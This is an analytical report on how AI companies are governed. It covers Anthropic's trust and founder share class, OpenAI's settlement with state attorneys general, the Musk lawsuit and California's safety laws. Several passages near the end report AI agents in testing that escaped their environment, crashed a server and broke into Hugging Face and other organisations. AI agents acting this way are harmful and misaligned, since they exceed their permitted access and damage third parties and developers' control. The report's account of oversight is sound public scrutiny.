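Before the listing, the main threat to the trust came from investors. AI Lab Watch's post about the charter quotes two alternative tests, one requiring 75% of the voting preferred stock apart from the earliest series, among other consents, and the other requiring 85% of all general votes. The post left open whether these were the supermajorities Anthropic had described or whether the separate trust agreement contained others. Under the 85% test, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could save the trust.

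The founders' 50.1% now prevents investors from reaching a majority of the general vote by themselves. That makes the trust safer from shareholders who want higher profits. But on thezvi's reading, the founders can still overrule the trust with the help of employees, who vote through Class E. How many votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

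Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties would have to agree. Both accounts can be right, since outsiders would find the structure nearly impossible to change, while the founders would need to persuade their own staff.

Those staff are an uncertain safeguard. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable equity took the chief executive's side against the board within days. Anthropic's weighting favours employees who have given more away, and they may care more about the company's purpose than about its share price. But pledged shares are worth more to the charity when the price is high, and staff who admire the founders may side with them for non-financial reasons.

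The designers had good reason to allow some override, because five unelected trustees could become careless or fall under someone's influence, and a company needs a way to remove them. But before the listing, investors could use this power to protect their profits. Now any coalition that uses it must include the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

### When the founders lose control

The founders' share has no expiry date, whereas Zoom accepted a 15-year limit in 2019. The process of ending it starts once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row, so at least five of the seven must have left. After a 450-day transition, the company takes the share back without paying for it, about 18 months after the fifth departure. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

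Employees lose their Class E votes at the same time. The trust keeps its right to elect most of the directors, and the Class A holders gain control of the other seats and of general questions. Thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, but thinks its members look better suited to good governance than to AI safety. He also expects the founders to keep control until after the arrival of the transformative AI that Anthropic itself anticipates, in which case these provisions would come too late to matter.

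Shareholders will also find it harder to replace directors at that stage. The board will divide into three similar-sized groups with staggered three-year terms, so voters can change only about a third of the elected directors each year. Companies once widely used this structure against hostile takeovers, but most large American ones now elect every director annually. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its stock. If the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose.

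### Protection from the market, or from everyone?

Anthropic presents founder control as a defence of its mission. It says its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and has warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Without founder control, a buyer with enough money could acquire the company and drop its safety work, and shareholders who wanted faster releases could vote for a merger. The founders' special share carries no claim on profits. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they have less to gain than most founders from putting money first.

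Critics object that nobody can remove the seven founders. Their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*), so they could sell most of their stock and stay in charge. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The group is also somewhat arbitrary, since Benjamin Mann, who has worked at the company since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no part in Founder LLC. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a post about a planned newspaper article, a business ethics professor calls the trust the best mechanism left for holding the founders to their mission and worries that the founders' new control might in effect surpass it.

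The trust already protects most of the board from the market, so the case for the founders' share depends on what it adds. It lets the founders block a takeover or a hostile charter amendment, which serves the mission as long as they believe in it. It also gives them three board seats and a part in overruling the trustees. Neither power is needed to resist shareholder pressure. The company could have given both the founders and the trustees a veto over changes to the trust. Then neither investors nor founders could have dismantled it without the trustees' consent, although removing a bad trustee would also have been harder.

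Much depends on how the founders will use their freedom. thezvi notes two points in Anthropic's S-1 that count against assuming they will use it for caution. The company's business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, without which it says it would lose to its rivals, and it doesn't intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose, and that remains possible. But control that shields insiders from shareholders also lets them ignore shareholders who ask for more safety. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which resisted activist shareholders for years over children's safety and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

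### Why investors gave up their votes

Fund managers had an unusually good chance to object. Technology shares fell in the weeks before the listing, and prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Buyers bargained over the price but not over control, and the founders' 50.1% did not change.

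The buyers were not in a strong position to do more, because they could not credibly threaten to walk away. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could have postponed the sale, although it had also promised to spend several hundred billion dollars on computing. Demand for the shares was also strong. They sold for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and closed the first day at $97.17. At that price, the 956 million shares the company sold would have raised about $13.5 billion more.

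Many investors do not negotiate. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that up to another 20% was to go to individual investors.

Bebchuk's argument that founders pay for bad terms through a lower price also works poorly here because it assumes the founders own most of what they sell. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company. If their voting power reduced the company's value by $10 billion, they would lose about $1 billion and the other owners $9 billion, but only the founders would have the benefit of control.

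Existing shareholders could have refused the new share class, since creating it required a charter amendment. They probably agreed because the listing gave them a chance to sell. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders also sold more than 23 million shares, which were worth nearly $2 billion at $83 each and made up about 1.4% of their holdings.

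Outsiders did get more information. In 2024 a blogger had to request Anthropic's charter from Delaware to learn how its trust worked, and still wasn't sure after reading it. Two years later, anyone could read the company's account of its share classes, supplier contracts and the ways founder control might harm investors. Disclosure gives outsiders no vote, but regulators and journalists can use it, and a listed company has to keep providing it.

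### Musk's control of SpaceX

When SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, power stayed concentrated in Musk through the ten-vote shares that he and other insiders hold. Anthropic spreads its founders' votes among seven people and lets a separate trust choose most of the board. SpaceX is not known to have a similar body.

In one respect, though, ten-vote shares restrain a founder more than Anthropic's special share does. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares.

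| Total shares after the company issues more | Founder's stake | Founder's votes with ten-vote shares | Votes under Anthropic's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 20% | 71% | 50.1% |
| Twice as many | 10% | 53% | 50.1% |
| Three times as many | 6.7% | 42% | 50.1% |

A founder with ten-vote shares slowly loses control if the company keeps issuing stock. This takes a lot of new stock, but AI companies need a lot of money. Under Anthropic's formula, however, no amount of later fundraising will move its founders below half of the votes.

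### What money has bought so far

| Funding event | What changed | Who gained control or profit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes investors, 2019 | Private returns allowed, up to a cap | Investors and staff |
| OpenAI's rounds of 2024 and 2025 | Caps removed, charity's power over the board kept | Investors and staff |
| Anthropic's Series C, 2023 | Trust receives its special stock | Independent trustees |
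| Anthropic's listing, 2026 | Founders receive 50.1% of general votes | Founders |
| SpaceX's listing, 2026 | Public buys shares with fewer votes | Musk keeps control |

Only one of these five events strengthened an independent check. Anthropic's founders had designed that check themselves and accepted it voluntarily, with investors' consent. OpenAI's rounds loosened a limit that was expensive for investors, and Anthropic's listing moved voting power from investors to founders. Investors did not use their money in any of the five to make unwilling insiders accept a limit for the public's benefit. Uber's investors did force a founder to give up power, but they took it for themselves.

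Five events at three companies are too few to establish how investors will always behave. A funding round can be a good time to add a limit, as Anthropic's Series C shows, because insiders have a date, lawyers and a charter that is already open for amendment. But someone other than the investors has to want the limit, and at Anthropic in 2023 the founders did.

### OpenAI's own listing

In late 2025 OpenAI was preparing to list and might file with regulators as early as the second half of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). By the time Anthropic listed, OpenAI did not plan to follow until 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, believed it would be ready by then. It was reportedly seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment.

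Fortune quoted a critic of OpenAI's structure who expected the company might ask the state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a good price. Anthropic's listing makes that request harder to justify, because buyers paid more than the planned price for shares in a company where a trust elects most of the board. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic's founders hold the general votes and can help overrule their trust, whereas its own foundation can replace every director. OpenAI may also meet more reluctant buyers, since the Korea Times notes that investors who already own Anthropic could decide they have enough money in AI and refuse the next company.

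If that happens, evidence from Anthropic suggests that buyers will first ask for a lower price. OpenAI's shareholders and staff would lose money from that discount, so they would again have a reason to seek looser rules instead of accepting it. This time, two officials who own no shares would have to agree.

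## What regulators and courts won later, and whether they needed the founding documents

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept OpenAI's charity in control of the business after the company had planned to end that control. They could do so because OpenAI's founders had set up a charity ten years earlier. Officials have also pursued AI companies under laws that apply regardless of what the founders promised, but so far those laws have governed what the companies do, not who runs them.

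### How OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control failed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October, after news of the planned conversion. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office spent a year and a half on the original plan and its replacement.

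OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and announced that the charity would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings' office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, but that is the officials' own account, and OpenAI was under other pressure. In March a federal judge had refused Elon Musk's request to block the conversion immediately but offered him a fast trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. Former employees and academics were also campaigning against the plan. But Musk had to win a lawsuit to stop the conversion, whereas the attorneys general could make the deal too risky to close by withholding their agreement.

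Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. Since OpenAI's founders had named humanity as the beneficiary, Jennings was entitled to act for everyone. Bonta's authority was less obvious, because OpenAI had incorporated in Delaware. The settlement he signed, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), cites a state law on charitable trusts that also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

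Lawyers could have disputed the limits of that law. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition against the restructuring but did not discuss in detail the petition's arguments about the scope of his authority or whether California or Delaware law should apply. The settlement left those questions undecided.

If OpenAI's founders had started an ordinary company, it would not have needed either attorney general's agreement to change its control terms. xAI dropped its benefit corporation status without asking anyone outside the company. In 2026, Anthropic's founders gained a majority of the general vote through a new share class, which required approval from stockholders but not from an attorney general. All three companies changed their control terms after their founding, but only OpenAI needed agreement from someone who could not profit from the change.

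### What the memorandum requires

OpenAI and Bonta signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a similar agreement the next day. The main terms leave the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, with real powers, though most of them have a gap.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N | The Foundation's board can give up the shares |
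| Consent | The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most new stock that votes on directors | The same people sit on both boards |
| Safety decisions | The business's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' money | The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" |
| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the Foundation and can halt the release of a model | OpenAI has to warn Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority, but does not need his consent |
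| Separate directors | The committee's chair stays off the business's board, and at least one more Foundation director must do so within a year | The memorandum asks for only two in all |
| Notice | Bonta gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California | He has no written veto |
| Reporting | The business publishes a report on its mission every year, and its leaders meet Bonta's office every quarter | OpenAI writes the report |

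Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% economic stake. Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. They belong to a coalition that opposes the current arrangement, and they present this as a risk to future investors. For the public it is an advantage, because the Foundation can stay in charge without keeping its economic stake. However, the memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, which leaves room for someone else to have the power of removal too.

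In the settlement, the attorneys general made it harder for OpenAI to abandon a safety commitment that insiders had made voluntarily. OpenAI's board gave the Safety and Security Committee its present powers by unanimous written consent on 15 September 2024, about three weeks before Jennings opened her review. Those powers include overseeing how OpenAI and its affiliates handle safety when they develop and release models. At the time, the board could have withdrawn these powers by another vote, without telling anyone. Under the memorandum, the committee keeps its authority, and a contract between the Foundation and the business must give it an effective right to approve actions that relate to safety. Bonta must receive that contract and any material amendment to it. The committee can demand a halt even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit a release.

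The 21-day notice ensures that Bonta learns of a change before it happens, but it does not give him a veto. Nobody outside xAI had such warning when that company gave up its benefit status. After receiving a notice, Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and demand any material information he lacks. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. If he objects, he has to go to court, and the memorandum sends disputes under it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He has also reserved all his other rights, including those under charity law.

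The memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it. A future attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from it out of sympathy for the company, or enforce terms that Bonta had neglected.

OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safer project also gained some support. The memorandum obliges OpenAI to keep publishing its Charter, which contains the pledge, and Jennings' office says the business will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. OpenAI left the pledge out of its new principles in April 2026, but an attorney general now has an argument for insisting on it.

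### What OpenAI got in return

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection. OpenAI could then replace its investors' capped returns with ordinary stock, collect money that depended on the change and prepare for a stock market listing. Bonta's promise was conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and disclosed all material facts, and on the deal being financially fair to the charity.

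The charity's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates who opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Both judgements are fair. The attorneys general preserved the charity's control of the board, which it would have lost under the December 2024 plan, and added duties that OpenAI had never had, such as the annual report, but the public lost the 2019 structure's caps on investors' returns.

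California also negotiated economic benefits for itself. OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of both the charity and the business in the state, and the memorandum's opening paragraphs emphasize jobs and tax revenue. The state would lose a lot if the industry left. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general owns no shares in OpenAI, but his state's finances can still give him a reason to go easy on it. Bonta sued the company a year after the memorandum anyway, so this incentive evidently did not decide everything.

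### The first year of the settlement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked each of the 20 terms against public information. It comes from critics of OpenAI at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, but it found no term that the company had clearly broken.

| Rating | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds Class N; the committee can halt releases |
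| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training on directors' duties |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; resources for the Foundation |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | The second Foundation-only director; the first annual report |

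The second line matters most, because for eight of the 20 terms the reviewers assumed that OpenAI had complied only because nothing public suggested otherwise. They could confirm just a quarter of the terms. The attorneys general can see more than the public, but they have published nothing about their meetings with the company. Soon after the review, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board, which met one of the two terms not yet due.

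The best evidence that the settlement provides real protection comes from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. He didn't describe the risks or say how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether the committee prevented harm or only postponed a few launches. Still, insiders accepted delays from a body that they had created and could not now easily dissolve, which is more than DeepMind's ethics board is known to have achieved.

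Nobody outside OpenAI knows what part the committee played in the events before the attack on Hugging Face, or whether anyone told it about them. Staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June and advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later AI agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. These were decisions about safety, on which directors may consider only the mission, and the committee had authority to intervene. All of its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety staff at the Foundation, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the business was the part that "ensures safety".

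Taylor's double role is typical. The Foundation's board has 11 members, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critics published a year after the settlement. Nine of them also sit on the board of the business. The attorneys general asked for separate directors to make the Foundation more independent, and they got two, Kolter and Christiano. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six votes would be enough to give up the Class N shares. Kolter and Christiano could object and alert the attorneys general, but they could not outvote the other nine.

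*OpenAI Report Card* is advocacy, and its grades reflect its authors' belief that the arrangement could never have worked, but some of its facts are relevant. It reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the settlement, when Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. Taylor's company is a business partner of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. None of this proves that a director put private interests first. But the independence test is weaker than it sounds, because the memorandum allows the board of the business to decide which of its own members count as independent.

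The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, which is about as critical of the company, rates the mission terms as met and found no public change since the deal closed. The attorneys general secured the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and a company can shorten the version it uses elsewhere without amending the certificate.

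So far, the settlement appears to have preserved the Foundation's legal powers better than its independence. Insiders have not tried to abolish the Class N shares or the committee, but the people who hold these powers depend on the business for information, and most of them help run it.

### Musk v. Altman and the time limit on founding promises

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $45 million in its early years, tried to enforce its founding promises as a donor. He argued that his gifts created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement in which people hold money that they must use for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust by building a for-profit business on top of the charity. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also claimed that the two men had unjustly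 enriched themselves. He had earlier pleaded two kinds of fraud as well, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and the judge had refused to dismiss his claims before trial.

Musk never had an easy case on the founding documents. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). The founders had discussed their promise in emails that showed OpenAI's early altruistic motives, and Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk when he complained about the structure. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show that he would probably win. A founder who wants donors to be able to enforce a promise should therefore put it in a signed agreement that names the purpose and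 says who can sue.

The trial lasted three weeks. A jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory because Musk sought remedies that an American judge decides, so the judge could have rejected its finding. She adopted it two days later. The first question on the verdict form was about the time limit, and jurors were to skip the rest if the claims were late. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, or whether Microsoft had helped it to do so. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, stresses that the outcome does not mean the court endorsed OpenAI's conversion.

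Time limits on lawsuits make founding promises harder to enforce, because companies usually drift away from them in small steps. Musk filed his federal lawsuit against OpenAI in 2024, five years after it announced its capped-profit business. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, since the charity still controls everything and the business may fail. If he waits until the harm is plain, the court may decide that he should have sued earlier. The promise also becomes worth fighting over only after the company succeeds, which can take longer than the law allows.

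The attorneys general did not face this problem because they were reviewing a transaction that had not yet happened. They didn't need to prove when OpenAI had first departed from its purpose. Each new change to the charity's rights will bring another notice and another chance to object. Outsiders with the right to refuse future steps can let several small ones pass and still refuse a large one, whereas a plaintiff who waits may lose the right to sue over past ones. This is another reason for founders to give an independent party the power to withhold consent, in addition to any right to sue.

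Musk's motives also limited what he could achieve for the public. He owned a competing laboratory, and the jurors heard Altman accuse him of trying to hobble OpenAI to help that laboratory. In his lawsuit's remaining claims, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through investment restrictions and exclusive deals for technology and computing power. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims, given the fierce competition in the industry.

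Musk said he would appeal. Because parts of the case are still open, he first needs the court to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which he requested on 19 May. Mondaq's commentary, which follows the case into August 2026, reports that the judge had not granted it and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the entire dispute. If the mediator succeeds, the parties will keep their negotiations confidential, and a court might never rule on whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

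### Laws that apply without a founding promise

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI without relying on charity law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, because AI agents escaped and broke into other organisations' systems. The state could bring either claim against any company operating in California, whatever its charter says.

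The legal basis affects what he can win. He is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the defendants surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company in which the Foundation's 26% stake was worth close to $200 billion by September, according to Not For Private Gain. A court could count more violations, for example one for each person misled, but the orders and the surrendered profits matter much more, though none of these remedies would give anyone a seat on the board.

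The complaint also shows that the settlement's meetings and reports had revealed little. The memorandum commits OpenAI to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations, but the office had to serve a subpoena in late September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office now alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had been open about the problem and would keep working with the office, and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a difficulty every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on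 the allegations.

One of the two defendants the attorney general is suing is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose assets he supervises. Any penalty it pays would come out of money meant for the public. He could have tried to enforce the memorandum instead, but he may have preferred general law because it carries penalties and doesn't require him to prove what "safety and security issues" means in a private agreement.

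California also has a law written for AI companies, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise serious concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations. Unlike a founding rule, such a law also binds founders who would never have volunteered for a limit.

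But companies write the frameworks themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI published one to comply with SB 53 and European rules, separate from the Preparedness Framework it already used to decide whether a model was safe to release. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker.

| | Preparedness Framework | Framework for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development at critical capabilities | Required in some areas | Absent |
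| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely left out |

The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, and a company has good reasons to write a legally binding document more carefully than a voluntary one. Still, OpenAI's voluntary commitments now go further than the ones the state can enforce, which suggests a problem with laws that enforce a company's own promises. Once breaking a promise carries a penalty, insiders risk more by making a generous one, so they promise less. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If legislators wrote those duties into the law, companies could no longer choose their own wording.

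In 2025, California legislators also introduced SB 813, which proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which proposed a public register of AI auditors. Like SB 53, these bills regulate conduct and don't set out to decide who appoints a company's directors or how many votes a founder may hold.

A law on conduct has to anticipate a harm or be worded broadly enough to cover an unexpected one, and officials then have to discover and prove a violation. Directors who control a company can object to anything, but they can also ignore a problem, as the Foundation's overlapping board may have done before July 2026. Nuisance law let Bonta act even though the board had not. At OpenAI, each source of power compensates reasonably well when the other fails. Anthropic's trust has a form of control, but an attorney general does not supervise it as he would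 a charity. At xAI and Meta, outsiders can rely only on laws on conduct.

### When the government wants fewer limits

Governments can also press a company to drop limits on how its AI is used. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense insisted that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

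The two restrictions came from Anthropic's rules for customers, not its charter, so its executives were free to drop them. The executives kept them even though this hurt the company considerably, which suggests that a limit can survive heavy pressure when insiders believe in it. Public benefit status probably made refusing a little easier, but did not require it. Different executives could have accepted the department's terms, and the public would have had no legal way to stop them.

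OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Its Safety and Security Committee may have had authority to review the contract, depending on what counts as a safety decision, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it did.

The dispute is a problem for people who expect the state to act as the outside enforcer. California wanted one AI company to be more careful in the same year that the federal government punished another for being too careful. A founding rule might have helped in the second case. If Anthropic's charter had required the trustees' consent to lift the two restrictions, its executives could have told the department that the decision was not theirs to make, and threatening them would have achieved less. The department could still have put pressure on the trustees, or on the customers and suppliers the company depends on, and Congress could override a charter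 by passing a law.

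## Do safety incidents and scandals produce constraints that last?

Anthropic's executives kept their limits on military use in 2026 even though the Pentagon punished the company for it. Google's executives adopted a similar limit in 2018 because their staff demanded it, and they dropped it in 2025.

Outsiders have used scandals to win four kinds of concession from AI companies. A change of control alters who can appoint people or block a decision. A disclosure gives outsiders information or frees people to talk. A conduct term sets rules for the company's behaviour that outsiders can enforce. A promise also concerns behaviour, but the company can withdraw it. The same wording can be a conduct term or a promise, depending on who can change it.

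### Google's weapons pledge

In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles listing uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms and weapons.

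The signatories were about 5% of Google's workforce, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter that brought back Sam Altman in 2023. Google probably gave in to so few because the contract was small, reportedly about $9 million at first, and AI engineers were scarce. The pledge soon became more expensive. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

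Nobody outside Google had any say over its AI principles, and the company's founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of uses it would not pursue, six years and eight months after publishing it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

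By then military work was worth more to Google, and its staff had less power to stop it. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. When Google deleted the pledge, no protest on the scale of 2018 followed. The pledge had also applied only to Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, reportedly took over the Maven work.

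### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

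Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that let OpenAI take those shares back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its exit papers.

This time, owning shares gave employees a reason to side with outsiders, because employees who might leave one day wanted the threat gone. Shares had the opposite effect in November 2023, when staff who expected a large payment wanted Altman back. The concession also cost OpenAI very little money.

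OpenAI cannot take back a release it has given. It could ask future leavers for new promises, although California's SB 53 now protects employees who raise serious safety concerns. The release did not change who ran the company, but it made later opposition easier. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Under the old agreements, any of them who had signed one would have risked their shares by joining the brief.

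### Meta's payments and Zuckerberg's votes

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, formerly Facebook, through shares that carry ten votes each. Those shares date from 2009, long before the company's main scandals. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Legislators and regulators in the United States and Europe opened inquiries.

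The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled with Facebook in July 2019. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted an order that runs for 20 years. It had to set up a board committee on privacy whose independent members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own, and he had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it left the company's leadership and incentives unchanged.

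Meta cannot cancel the FTC's order on its own, so the order has outlasted the public anger that produced it. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order and proposed stricter terms, which Meta contested. An order like this stays in force for years, but its effect depends on whether the commission notices breaches and is willing to fight over them.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, The Straits Times reported. The maximum is about 9% of its 2025 revenue, roughly the same share of annual revenue as the $5 billion it agreed to pay in 2019. Meta can treat payments of that size, years apart, as a cost of doing business. Zuckerberg kept his majority of the votes after both settlements.

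Shareholders once stopped Mark Zuckerberg from strengthening his control of Facebook. In 2016 the company planned to issue shares without votes, which would have let him sell or give away most of his stock and still keep control. Investors sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. No scandal was involved, and the investors only had to block a change. They could not have made Zuckerberg give up votes he already had.

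### What OpenAI disclosed and changed after July 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. In late August OpenAI published a technical report and an independent one that it had commissioned. It also notified other affected organisations (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Anthropic, a competitor, then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

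IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's allegation that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80. Most of these were probably not successful attacks. Still, if the allegation is right, the public knew of about a third of them, and learned the larger figure only because an official with a subpoena had asked.

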